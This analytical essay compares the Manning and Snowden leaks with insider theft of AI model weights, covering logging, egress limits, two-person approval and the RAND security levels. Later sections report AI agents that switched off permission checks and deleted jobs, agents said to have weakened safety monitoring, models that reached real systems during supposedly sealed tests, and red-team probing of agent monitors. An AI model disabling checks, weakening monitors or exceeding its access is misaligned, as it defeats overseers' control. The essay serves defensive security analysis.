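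This limits what named logging could have achieved. CIDNE had an export function so that people could use its reports in other programs, according to Patrick Hoeffel's evidence in the U.S. Army's *Stipulation of Expected Testimony* (2013). A log with names would have shown Manning's account using that function repeatedly, and she had an explanation for that. The log would have saved investigators work after her arrest, but they already had her name from Adrian Lamo. One Army investigator testified that most of the investigation plan came from Lamo's material and Manning's personnel file, according to O'Brien, in *US v Pfc. Manning, Adrian Lamo, confidential informant for US Government*.

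A good log might have done more to protect the diplomatic cables. Manning copied the Reykjavik cable to a disc on 15 February, and WikiLeaks published it within hours of receiving it. She didn't start downloading the full set of cables until 28 March. That gave the State Department more than five weeks to find out who had opened a two-page cable about Iceland's debts. If few other people had read it, the log might have identified her before she took the other 250,000.

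An IP address would have been enough for this, but the State Department's server was not keeping its log at the time. Even a quick arrest would not have prevented the leak of the war reports, which Manning had already sent to WikiLeaks on 3 February.

A bulk-download alert could also have protected the cables. Manning's main download took 13 days, and she carried the disc out on 10 April, so a reviewer who checked alerts once a week would have had time to act. A captain had told the analysts to read the cables and use them in their work, and Manning could have given that as her reason. It would have explained an interest in Iraq, but not a copy of almost everything on the server.

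Blocking disc drives would have had the largest effect. Every set of documents that Manning described removing left the office on a disc. Without discs, she could still have carried the Reykjavik cable out on paper, but not hundreds of thousands of reports and cables or the video of the airstrike. Wget also reached her classified computer on a disc, so preventing the computer from reading discs would have kept it out.

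However, the military might not have blocked her disc drive. When it restricted disc-writing after the leak, most of the machines it exempted were in war zones, and her unit needed backups. On an exempt machine, the new software would have reported each disc she wrote. A supervisor who saw the report could have checked the conference room and found the disc there, properly labelled.

Two-person transfer would have faced a similar problem with the war reports. A colleague would probably have approved a backup that the whole section could use, and that approval would have covered writing the disc, not what Manning did with it days later. The control would have had a better chance of stopping her from copying the files on Guantánamo detainees, because an analyst in eastern Baghdad would have struggled to explain why she needed them all.

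### How much did they fear being caught?

Manning's February 2013 statement contains evidence both for and against the idea that she feared being identified. She told the judge that nobody at WikiLeaks had pressured her and that she took "full responsibility". She was pleading guilty at the time, so her actions in 2010 are better evidence.

Before turning to WikiLeaks, Manning telephoned *The Washington Post* and spoke to a reporter for about five minutes. She then left a message for *The New York Times* with her Skype number and personal email address. Someone who mainly feared exposure would hardly have done that. Yet she sent the war reports to WikiLeaks through Tor, a network that hides a user's location and identity, and in her covering note she suggested waiting 90 to 100 days, partly to work out how to protect the source. She didn't turn Tor on when she sent the Farah files that spring.

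In May Manning told Lamo her name, although they had never met. At the trial, Lamo confirmed points from their chats that her lawyer read to him. According to Vice's *The Court Transcript of Everything Bradley Manning Told Adrian Lamo Is Heartbreaking*, she had written that she feared being misunderstood more than being caught, and that she was perhaps "too traumatized" to care about the consequences. She had also said she was "honestly scared". Her lawyer chose passages that made her sympathetic. The chats also took place after the leaks, when she was isolated and had lost her place in the office, so they may not describe how she felt in January.

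Another line from the chats suggests she thought the risk was low. She listed "weak logging" and "weak counter-intelligence" among the failings that had made the leak possible, and called the combination "a perfect storm", as quoted in JINSA's *Wikileaks, The Responsibility*. Clapper used the same phrase about Snowden's case four years later. If she had noticed these weaknesses before she started, better monitoring might have deterred her.

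The best time for a reviewer to call Manning about the exports would have been between 8 January and 3 February, while she was still undecided. She said she took the reports on leave so that she could decide what to do with them. She asked her boyfriend what he would do with documents the public ought to see, and he seemed confused by the question. A call then might have worked like the hospital emails that stopped most snooping, but that is a guess.

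Before her sentencing in August 2013, Manning said she had to "pay the price" and should have worked "more aggressively inside the system", Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2013) reported. She had an obvious reason to say this, since the judge was about to sentence her. By her own account, she had tried to work inside the system once, in March 2010, when she told officers that men detained by the Iraqi police had only printed a critique of corruption in the prime minister's government. The officers told her to drop it. She had sent WikiLeaks the war reports a month before that.

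The threat of identification was much less of a deterrent to Snowden, who named himself four days after the first articles. He also knew what could happen to a leaker. A colleague in Hawaii remembered him defending Manning, who had been in custody for nearly two years when Snowden arrived there.

Snowden was careful not to be caught early, though. According to the House Intelligence Committee, he first wrote to the journalist Glenn Greenwald under the name "Cincinnatus". He left for Hong Kong without telling his girlfriend or his visiting mother where he was going, and he revealed his name only when he was abroad. This suggests that he cared about punishment but expected to avoid it, and that he was more afraid of being stopped than of people knowing what he had done.

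A log that would identify Snowden afterwards was therefore unlikely to deter him. A high chance of being stopped while copying might have led him to take fewer files or leave sooner, but it probably would not have made him give up if he was as committed as he later said. In a 2014 statement quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Snowden Used Cheap Software to Take NSA Docs* (2014), he said he had acted "to inform the public about the government's actions".

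### The controls compared

The table gives a judgement of how each control would have performed if it had been working when the copying began. The word in brackets shows the level of confidence in that judgement.

| Control | Manning | Snowden |
|---|---|---|
| Logging tied to a person | Documented the copying (high); exposed her before she took the cables (low); deterred her (low) | Documented the copying, as the existing logs largely did (high); did not deter him (high) |
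| Bulk-download alerts | Exposed the cable download in time, if someone reviewed the alert within 13 days (medium); only documented the war reports (medium) | Only documented the copying if based on volume (medium); exposed him in time if based on what he copied (low) |
| Disabled removable media | Blocked nearly everything, if the rule covered her computer (high) | Blocked removals after March 2013 (medium); made little difference before then (low) |
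| Two-person transfer | Slowed the war reports (medium); blocked the Guantánamo files and most of the cables (low) | Blocked most of the leak if the second person inspected the files (medium); only slowed it if they just signed (medium) |
| Fewer privileged users | No effect, because she was an ordinary user (high) | Little effect (medium) |

Snowden would probably have kept his privileged access even if the number of privileged users had been cut, because his job as an administrator required it. Tighter limits on that access might have kept him out of colleagues' personal drives, but they would not have blocked the file-sharing site, which he could have read as an ordinary user with the same clearance.

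The more relevant control for that site was document tagging, which Anderson described in 2013. According to KPBS, the NSA planned to tag sensitive documents so that only people who needed them could open them and supervisors could see what those people did with them. Tags might have restricted Manning too, since an analyst in Iraq had no clear need for cables about Iceland. But she told the court that her job was to look "anywhere and everywhere" for information, and her superiors expected it. Joel Brenner, a former NSA inspector general, warned that the agency still had to get information quickly to the people who needed it. Whoever assigned the tags would have had to decide in advance which documents an analyst might need.

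## How does stealing model weights differ from copying documents?

Model weights are easier to lock away than documents because hardly anyone needs to read them. When someone asks a chatbot a question, a server runs the model and sends back only the answer, so the weights never leave the server. Most of a company's own staff can use its models the same way.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, based much of its advice on this difference, and newer research still builds on it. The size of a weight file also helps the defender. But a thief can use stolen weights in secret, whereas Manning and Snowden wanted people to read what they took, so logs that nobody reviews are much less useful for guarding weights.

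### Who needs a copy?

Hundreds of thousands of people used SIPRNet, and the State Department could hardly have stopped them from downloading cables without defeating the purpose of sharing them. An AI company, by contrast, can forbid the export of weights by default. To guard against insiders, RAND recommends that no more than 20 people be able to copy the weights, and that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy. Legitimate reasons to make a full copy, such as opening a new data centre, are probably rare enough for these rules to work.

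An alert on bulk copying of weights is therefore more likely to be real. In the invented example of a network with 40,000 users, only about 1 in 220 alerts flagged a real copier. Suppose instead that an alert goes off only when somebody moves a full set of weights without an approved request, and that a badly configured program triggers it by mistake once a month. If a thief is at work and the alert again has a 90 per cent chance of catching that person in any month, there will be on average 0.9 real alerts a month and one false one, so nearly half will be real. A reviewer who gets only one or two alerts a month can investigate each properly.

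The few people who move weights as part of their job are the hardest to monitor because bulk transfers are normal for them, as they were for Snowden. The approval rule matters most for this group because it gives reviewers a list of requests to compare with the transfers.

Companies may find it hard to tightly limit access to model weights. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. In 2024, popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work gave users full access to the weights. A company that restricts access this much has to replace those tools or confine them to an isolated network, and either choice slows its researchers down.

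### Size and time

A model's weights are numbers called parameters. If a model has one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, the file is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second would move it in 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. If the company sets an egress limit (a cap on the speed of outgoing data) of 10 megabits per second, a hundredth of that speed, the transfer takes about 18.5 days.

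Manning's cables were tiny by comparison. *Guardian brokers third major Wikileaks release* (Ponsford, 2010) reports that a Guardian reporter received about 250,000 of them on a memory stick, as 1.6 gigabytes of text. The table assumes that each transfer uses the whole connection.

| What someone copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diplomatic cables, as text | 1.6 gigabytes | 13 seconds | 21 minutes |
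| One trillion parameters, two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| The same model at half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| The same model at a tenth of its full size | 200 gigabytes | 27 minutes | 1.9 days |
| Ten billion parameters, two bytes each | 20 gigabytes | 2.7 minutes | 4.4 hours |

Under the same cap, copying the cables would have taken 21 minutes, while copying a full-size model would take more than two weeks, giving the company time to notice. RAND suggests a much tighter limit of 1 gigabyte of output a month for each approved researcher who runs their own programs on the weights. At that rate, Manning could have taken all the cables within two months, but one person would need about 167 years to remove 2 terabytes, and 50 people working together would need more than three years.

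Compression weakens this protection. Engineers often store each parameter in half a byte to make a model cheaper to run, and the model still performs fairly well. RAND therefore advises companies to set their limits as if the weights were a tenth of their actual size or less, which reduces the 18.5 days to under two. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that models can shrink far more than normal practice suggests. Small models have little of this protection even before compression, and RAND warned that limits on output might no longer be a workable defence if much smaller models became dangerous.

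Compression can help the defender too. A server that answers customers can't have an egress limit lower than those customers need. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that ordinary text is generally easier to compress than weights, so a company that compresses its models' answers before sending them could set a stricter limit without cutting customers off. In 2024, experts disagreed sharply about this kind of control. Some told RAND that it was extremely useful and need not significantly restrict legitimate use, while others said it was ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

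An egress limit slows transfers over the network, but it leaves a larger gap for insiders because it doesn't stop them from copying the weights to a portable drive. A pocket-sized drive can hold 2 terabytes, and Harold Martin had about 50 terabytes at home. Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude thieves who can plug in a drive, so their transfer times don't apply to an employee with access to the machines. The 18.5-day figure therefore holds only if the company also controls removable media and access to its server rooms.

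### Part of a file

A single stolen document can be worth publishing on its own, as the Reykjavik cable was. A small part of a weight file may be worthless, because a model needs its parameters to work together. RAND wrote that it was unclear whether 1 per cent of a model's weights would be of any meaningful use. The main exception is a "mixture of experts", a common design that divides much of the model into sections and uses only some of them for each input. A quarter of such a model might give a thief dangerous capabilities.

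An alert partway through a transfer is therefore more valuable for weights than for documents. If a reviewer had stopped Manning halfway through her 13-day download, she would still have had more than 100,000 cables. Stopping an 18-day transfer of weights on the ninth day may prevent most of the harm, though acting the day after it finishes prevents none.

Once a complete copy of a model's weights has leaked, nobody can get it back, which is also true of documents. In 2011 the full set of US embassy cables, including the names of sources, was circulating on a file-sharing network, and a book by Guardian journalists had printed the password. WikiLeaks then published all of them on its own website, according to *WikiLeaks publishes all 251,000 US embassy cables*.

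After documents are stolen, a government can limit the damage by warning its sources, changing code words and revising its plans. But an AI company can't switch off a stolen model, add safeguards to it or see what people use it for. The model will keep working as well as it did on the day of the theft, although better models will eventually make it less valuable.

Working out what was taken is easier for weights than for documents, but also less useful. The Pentagon reviewed 1.5 million documents because it didn't know which ones Snowden had removed. After a theft of weights, investigators mainly need to know which model the thief copied and whether the copy was complete, but the company can do little with the answers to limit the damage.

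### A theft that nobody announces

In the government cases, the reason to examine the logs usually came from outside. A theft of weights may never give the company such a reason. The thief takes a copy, so the original stays in place and the company's service runs as usual. A foreign laboratory could run the model for years, or study it to improve its own models, without publishing anything that would lead a journalist to call the company for comment. If the company reads its logs only after an incident, it may never read the ones that recorded the theft, and it may delete them on schedule, much as the State Department's firewall overwrote its oldest entries.

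This is the most important difference for audit trails. When leaked documents are published, investigators know to check the access log, which can help them identify the leaker and work out what was copied even if nobody had reviewed it before. Stolen weights may never be published, so an unreviewed log of access to them may be useless. Routine review and alerts therefore matter more for weights than they did for cables.

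Nobody knows how common secret thefts are. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Most of these attacks were not thefts of AI models, but they suggest that a lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that models are safe. The CIA task force on Vault 7 admitted the same about the agency's own data.

The known leaks of model weights came to light because somebody posted the files online. By 2024, RAND knew of one clear case and one arguable case of a leading model leaking irretrievably. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, after the company had shared it with outside researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral followed in January 2024. Like the government cases, these are a biased sample, because a theft that stayed secret would not be counted.

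A company can make stolen weights easier to trace if they surface. Brown and colleagues tested forensic watermarks, hidden marks in the weights that help an owner establish where a copy came from, and found that they required few resources and were reasonably robust. A watermark could link a copy to its source, as the illegible bullet point allegedly linked a newspaper article to Aurelio Perez-Lugones's printout. But the owner has to obtain the suspect weights first, and a government that keeps them on its own machines is unlikely to hand them over.

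### Who would take weights?

A weight file is a long list of numbers that nobody can read, so an insider who wants to expose wrongdoing at an AI company would get more from its emails and test results. Weights mainly attract people who want to use or sell the model.

One exception is an employee who believes everyone should have access to powerful models and posts the weights online. The company would probably find out quickly and could check its logs immediately, but by then anyone might have downloaded a copy.

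A seller wants to keep the money and stay out of prison, so the risk of being caught should deter them more than it deterred Snowden. This is a reason to tell staff about the monitoring, as the restaurant study suggests. But a seller also has good reason to stay quiet afterwards. An employee who leaves to start a rival company has to offer the stolen model to customers to make money from it, and the former employer can then test it and may recognise it.

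States can recruit insiders through bribery or threats, or train people before they apply for a job. RAND notes that recruiters need not reveal who they work for and can invent a cause to suit the employee. They might tell someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast that the theft would help slow it down. Ana Montes, who worked in US intelligence, spied for Cuba for well over a decade because she opposed American policy in Central America. Like some leakers, she acted from conviction, but she did not seek publicity.

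Deterrence may fail if a foreign government has threatened an employee's family, but requiring at least two people to copy weights could still stop the theft. It might even protect the employee, who could truthfully say they were unable to make the copy.

### Methods that fit in a notebook

Limits on copying weights do little to protect the knowledge of how to train a model. RAND observed in 2024 that a model's design is far smaller than its weights and that an engineer could leave with the design in their head. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the 2024 framework to such knowledge, which includes designs, training methods and ways of preparing data. It found that some of the most valuable ideas have no "size defense" and could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

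Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training a chatbot on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this technique before its inventors published it could have made each of their later models much more useful.

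Controls on model weights may do little to stop someone who wants information shared in conversation, as a criminal case from autumn 2026 illustrates. On 30 September, OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room. The FBI later arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The charge is unproven, and the complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. If the allegation is true, a log of access to the weights would not have recorded the attempt.

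*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers said the case showed AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. The main remedy that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had proposed in July was to divide sensitive knowledge into compartments, so that few people know all of it. This is the "need to know" rule that American intelligence agencies relaxed after 2001, and it has the same drawback. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams, and strict compartments would stop many of them from hearing about each other's work. The experts consulted for the 2026 study largely agreed that strong protection would be expensive, but disagreed about when it would be worth the expense.

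## What do AI companies do about insiders, and what do the government cases add?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requires a second person to approve any employee's access to its model weights. In May 2025 it first said this rule was in force, and it has since added other controls. But it doesn't claim that these controls would stop employees who are entitled to ask for access, and those employees are the best placed to steal the weights.

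### Whom the controls are meant to stop

The approval rule began as a recommendation in July 2023, when Anthropic proposed that nobody at an AI company should have permanent access to its most important systems. Anyone who needed access would give a business reason and ask a coworker to approve it for a limited time. Large technology companies already worked this way, and Anthropic argued that small AI companies could too.

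The working version is part of ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a set of protections Anthropic applies to its more capable models. According to Anthropic's May 2025 report on these protections, a researcher who needs to open a model's weights must prove her identity with a physical security key and give a reason, and a second person has to authorise the request at that time. The permission later expires automatically. Anthropic also set egress limits on the systems that hold the weights, although it called them "preliminary". Security events go to a central log, and software alerts staff to unusual ones. Security work occupied 5.2 per cent of the company's employees, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent it had expected to need.

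Earlier that month, Anthropic had narrowed the range of insiders these protections were meant to resist. According to its list of changes, the old policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all "sophisticated" insiders and anyone a state had recruited or coerced.

Anthropic's term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because it describes access rather than skill. Anthropic defined it as someone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. By that test Manning was a sophisticated insider, because she had permission to open the databases she copied. Anthropic does claim to resist basic insiders, such as an accountant who has no legitimate route to the weights.

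Anthropic still has a control for the insiders it excludes, because two-person control applies to the employees who can request access. Anthropic doesn't claim that this is enough. The NSA was less candid when it reported unfinished work as complete.

Anthropic's explanation has also become plainer. In 2025 it excluded state programmes, including those that recruit insiders, saying its models would add little to the harm those programmes could already do. In February 2026 it wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". According to a security practitioner's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), sophisticated insiders were still out of scope in August, when the company added that no leading AI developer met that standard. Yet Anthropic recommends a standard that it admits it doesn't meet. The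 third version of its policy recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

### Promised, in place or checked

Most public information about these controls comes from Anthropic. The table separates what the company has promised, what it says is working, and what outsiders have examined.

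| Control | Proposed or promised | Described as in place | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second person approves access to weights | July 2023 | May 2025 | Auditors reviewed an early design; findings not public |
| Egress limits | No earlier date given | May 2025, as "preliminary" | Early design only |
| Central log with alerts | October 2024 | May 2025 | Early design only |
| Outgoing traffic from computing clusters blocked by default | No earlier date given | August 2026 | No published check |
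| Monitoring of AI agents used inside the company | No earlier date given | February 2026, for part of their activity | An outside tester found weaknesses |
| AI search of company records for signs of insiders | Due January 2027 | Not yet | Not yet |
| Resistance to staff who can get access to weights | Improvements promised in May 2025, with no date | Not claimed | None |

The only detailed outside test in the table concerns AI agents rather than people. A staff member of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to get past the monitoring of Anthropic's internal agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

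Auditors have also certified Anthropic under general security standards such as ISO 27001. These certificates are evidence that a company manages security in an orderly way, but they don't show whether an employee could steal the weights. The CIA network from which Joshua Schulte stole hacking tools had met all of the agency's own requirements.

Anthropic's August 2026 report lists ten controls for protecting model weights, but caveats on six of them are blacked out, and readers can't tell which six. The redactions are reasonable because a published weakness helps a thief, but they also keep outsiders from telling a strong control from one with large exceptions.

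OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, also requires stronger security for more capable models, including access restrictions, monitoring and independent audits. It sets requirements, so it isn't evidence of how far OpenAI has met them. Such frameworks are also largely voluntary, as Anthropic (2026) acknowledged about its own when it announced the third version.

### RAND's five levels

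The 2024 RAND study gives companies a common scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers it could probably stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professional hackers with modest resources, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 the routine operations of leading state agencies, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

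RAND first addresses insiders at SL3 but asks for much more at SL4 and SL5, because a state can recruit an employee. SL4 adds an advanced insider-threat programme and occasional tests of employees' integrity. Companies must also protect their logs in hardware and search them for anomalies. At SL5, nobody may work near the weights unsupervised, a rule similar to the one in the Air Force's no-lone zones for nuclear weapons. Except in production use, the weights sit on a completely isolated network, and even approved staff can't take large amounts of data out of the room.

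SL5 also calls for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive Top Secret material. That alone would give little assurance against insiders, because Snowden and Teixeira both took Top Secret documents. SL5's supervision and limits on taking data out matter more.

RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5. Experts mostly agreed about the lowest levels but disagreed deeply about the highest. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They argued most over measures likely to harm productivity, collaboration and workplace culture. Only two of RAND's 32 interviewees specialized in insider threats, so its advice on insiders probably rests on less expertise than its advice on hackers.

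Google DeepMind uses this scale in its Frontier Safety Framework. The February 2025 version recommended SL2 for models with certain dangerous capabilities and up to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. As with OpenAI's framework, recommending a level does not show that the company has reached it.

Work has begun on detailed requirements for the top level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), published in March and updated in June, adapts the US government's main catalogue of security controls to AI. Its 43 controls focus on buildings, hardware and staffing, which companies would have to start planning now to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. To guard against insiders, the standard sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity, with stricter vetting at each higher level. More than 50 people, including decision-makers at AI companies and national security officials, are working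 on an SL5 standard and roadmap, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways research methods could leak and proposed five similar levels for protecting them.

RAND advised companies to begin at once with steps that don't depend on new buildings: cutting the number of people who can access the weights, setting up insider-threat programmes and hiring outsiders to simulate attacks.

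### Linwei Ding and later cases

The best-documented insider theft at an AI company involved technical plans, not weights. Prosecutors alleged in a March 2024 indictment that Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains and runs AI models. Ding founded an AI company in China while still working at Google.

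In early December 2023, Google noticed a further upload, which Ding had made while in China. When an investigator asked about it, he said he had wanted evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. On 29 December, three days after he resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a company. According to the indictment, Google searched his past network activity only after learning this, and found a year of earlier uploads. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

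Google's monitoring did better than that in most of the government cases, because it picked up the December upload within days. But Google's records already showed a year of earlier copying, and the company didn't check them until it received outside information. Like Snowden's colleagues, Google seems to have trusted the suspect's explanation too much. If it had searched his past uploads on the day of the interview, it would have found the earlier copying three weeks sooner, though still long after he took the files.

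In 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer over a recording device in a conference room, a charge that remains unproven. That spring, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to use its models for work they hadn't been assigned. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks until an outsider tipped off Anthropic, which closed it the same day. The contractors did not reach any weights, but as in the government cases, the response was fast but began only after someone outside raised the alarm.

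### Logs that somebody can use

The government cases support several lessons for AI companies, and each has a cost.

A log should show which person acted. Most of the systems Manning used recorded only the machine, and Snowden used colleagues' credentials. A security key like Anthropic's ties each entry to whoever holds the key, which is much better than a password, but a key can also be passed to someone else. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States, so the door log recorded Ding as being there. Google's cameras showed that someone else had used the badge.

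Companies now also have to tie the actions of software to a person. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes that this agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no record to check because it wasn't logging the employee's use of AI. AI agents now have much the same access as staff. According to ABC News, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some agents had weakened its safety monitoring.

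The objection to naming everyone in every log is that it can compromise the privacy of customers as well as employees. As of February 2026, a small minority of Anthropic's staff had opted out of having their coding agents monitored, for example because they worked with customer data that the monitor could not yet protect. Such exceptions can be justified, but a company should know who has them and record those people's access to weights in some other way.

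Companies should also store logs where administrators can't alter or delete them. Prosecutors said that Schulte deleted logs. Companies should also keep logs long enough to investigate copying that they discover late. The State Department's firewall overwrote its own logs. Google searched Ding's records about 19 months after his first upload, and if it had kept them for only a year, it would have lost the evidence of roughly the first seven months of copying.

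Someone should also be alerted when a log stops. The State Department's cable server failed to keep its log for ten months, and Anthropic had a similar failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting applied to about 50,000 contractors switched off both the filters that block dangerous biology questions and the record of what those filters would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. An alert for a stopped log has few drawbacks. Keeping logs for a long time has more, because it needs storage and creates a detailed record of employees' work that a thief or an overbearing manager could misuse. Locking administrators out of the logging system can also slow repairs when it breaks.

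Somebody has to read the logs for signs of misuse. While Manning was using Intelink, staff reviewed its search log every week, but only to check that the system was recording properly. In 2026 Anthropic also failed to examine its records closely enough, though the incidents weren't insider thefts. Its models gained access to real computer systems during tests that should have been sealed off. The first incident, in April, went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

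People can't read every transcript in full. Anthropic says the software that watched its coding agents flagged about 10,000 items a week in February 2026. Other software filtered and summarised them, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts, or one for every 500 flags. By August the company was sending about 50 cases a week for manual review.

Anthropic plans to have AI search central records of all its critical development work for worrying behaviour by people and other AI systems, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". The searches could find patterns that no reviewer would have time to look for. They would also examine nearly everything researchers do, which the workplace studies suggest some of them would resent.

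### Blocking and approving

Companies should block the export of weights before they rely on alerts. The NSA had alerts for unusual traffic, but none went off for Snowden. In Manning's case, disabling the disc drive on her computer would have stopped nearly everything she took. By August 2026, Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and its February report describes a control that prevents anyone from writing weights to storage outside the protected area.

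Tightening security can take many people away from other work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet set conditions before they returned to their old work, and most had done so by early summer. The effort covered far more than blocking exports, so it doesn't show how much work that control alone would take.

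Full isolation would be more burdensome still. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes to measure the loss of productivity and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic's *Previous goals* acknowledges that the project had not focused on the physical security that such a network would need. Physical security would matter more than network isolation for stopping a thief with a portable drive.

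Exceptions can undo a block. When the Pentagon restricted disc-writing after Manning's leak, most of the computers it exempted were in war zones, where she had worked. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining tasks. It didn't publish how many exceptions there were, or whether they covered the people who handle weights.

The second approver has to check the request independently. Snowden's colleagues trusted him enough to lend him their credentials, and would probably have approved his transfers too. A useful approver compares the request with a work order, checks where the copy is going, and confirms afterwards that no other copy was made. It also helps if the requester can't choose the approver. Anthropic's public documents state that a second employee must agree, but don't specify what that employee has to verify.

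Suppose a company's staff make 30 requests a day to open the model weights. If an approver spends ten minutes checking each one, the checks take five hours and researchers have to wait. Clicking "yes" after 20 seconds cuts the total to ten minutes but stops almost nobody. The best solution is to reduce the number of requests. If better tools let most researchers work without opening the weights, and requests fall to three a day, careful checks take half an hour.

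RAND also thought that more restricted tools could greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity. Someone has to build those tools first, and researchers may find them slower or less flexible than direct access.

### Counting and checking

A company should count its privileged users before claiming to have reduced them. The NSA reported a reduction but couldn't support its starting figure, and the number of privileged users then rose. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. Three years earlier it had recommended that no person have such access. The reduction is welcome, but Anthropic gave no figures, so nobody outside the company can judge whether it was large.

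A company might object that publishing the figure would help someone looking for an employee to recruit. It could instead give the figure to an outside auditor, along with the date and method of the count. The count should include automated accounts, because an insider who controls one can use its access rights. To keep the list accurate, the company has to ask people regularly to justify their access. This interrupts their work, and people will sometimes lose access they need.

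Outsiders should check whether a control is finished. Auditors found that some security projects the NSA had reported as complete had not achieved their aim. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for similar checks, including audits that test whether a sample of controls works. Published results from such an audit would be more useful than another list of controls.

Arrangements for outside review have grown stronger. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints many of the company's directors, the power to request external reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company. Either step could lead to an audit of who can copy the weights, but that isn't guaranteed.

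The main objection to audits is that auditors need access, which makes each one another possible insider. Detailed findings could also show a thief where to look. The Pentagon's inspector general handled this by blacking out procedures and numbers but publishing its verdict on each of the seven projects it examined. An AI company could do the same, though audits would still take time from the engineers who would otherwise be fixing the problems.

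### Staff who raise safety concerns

Controls against theft also affect employees who think their company is acting dangerously. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

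The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public evidence can't settle who is right. A company needs to be able to enforce rules about sensitive information, even on safety researchers, but it could also use those rules to punish people who tell evaluators something inconvenient. Neither account establishes that access logs played a part. Even if they did, a log could show that someone opened or sent a document, but not whether that person was allowed to discuss it with METR. Similarly, the logs at Manning's trial could show what she had downloaded, but not whether downloading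 it broke a rule.

A protected channel for complaints can help with that question by setting out in advance what employees may disclose and to whom. It may also prevent some leaks. Manning had already leaked the war reports when officers told her to drop her complaint about the Iraqi detainees, but a better response might have given her a reason not to leak the cables. A channel won't deter someone who wants to sell weights, but it makes that person easier to distinguish from a worried colleague.

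In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting breaches of its safety rules and protecting those who report them. The update added more ways to report and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. The company runs the reporting process itself, so staff have to trust the people they may be complaining about.

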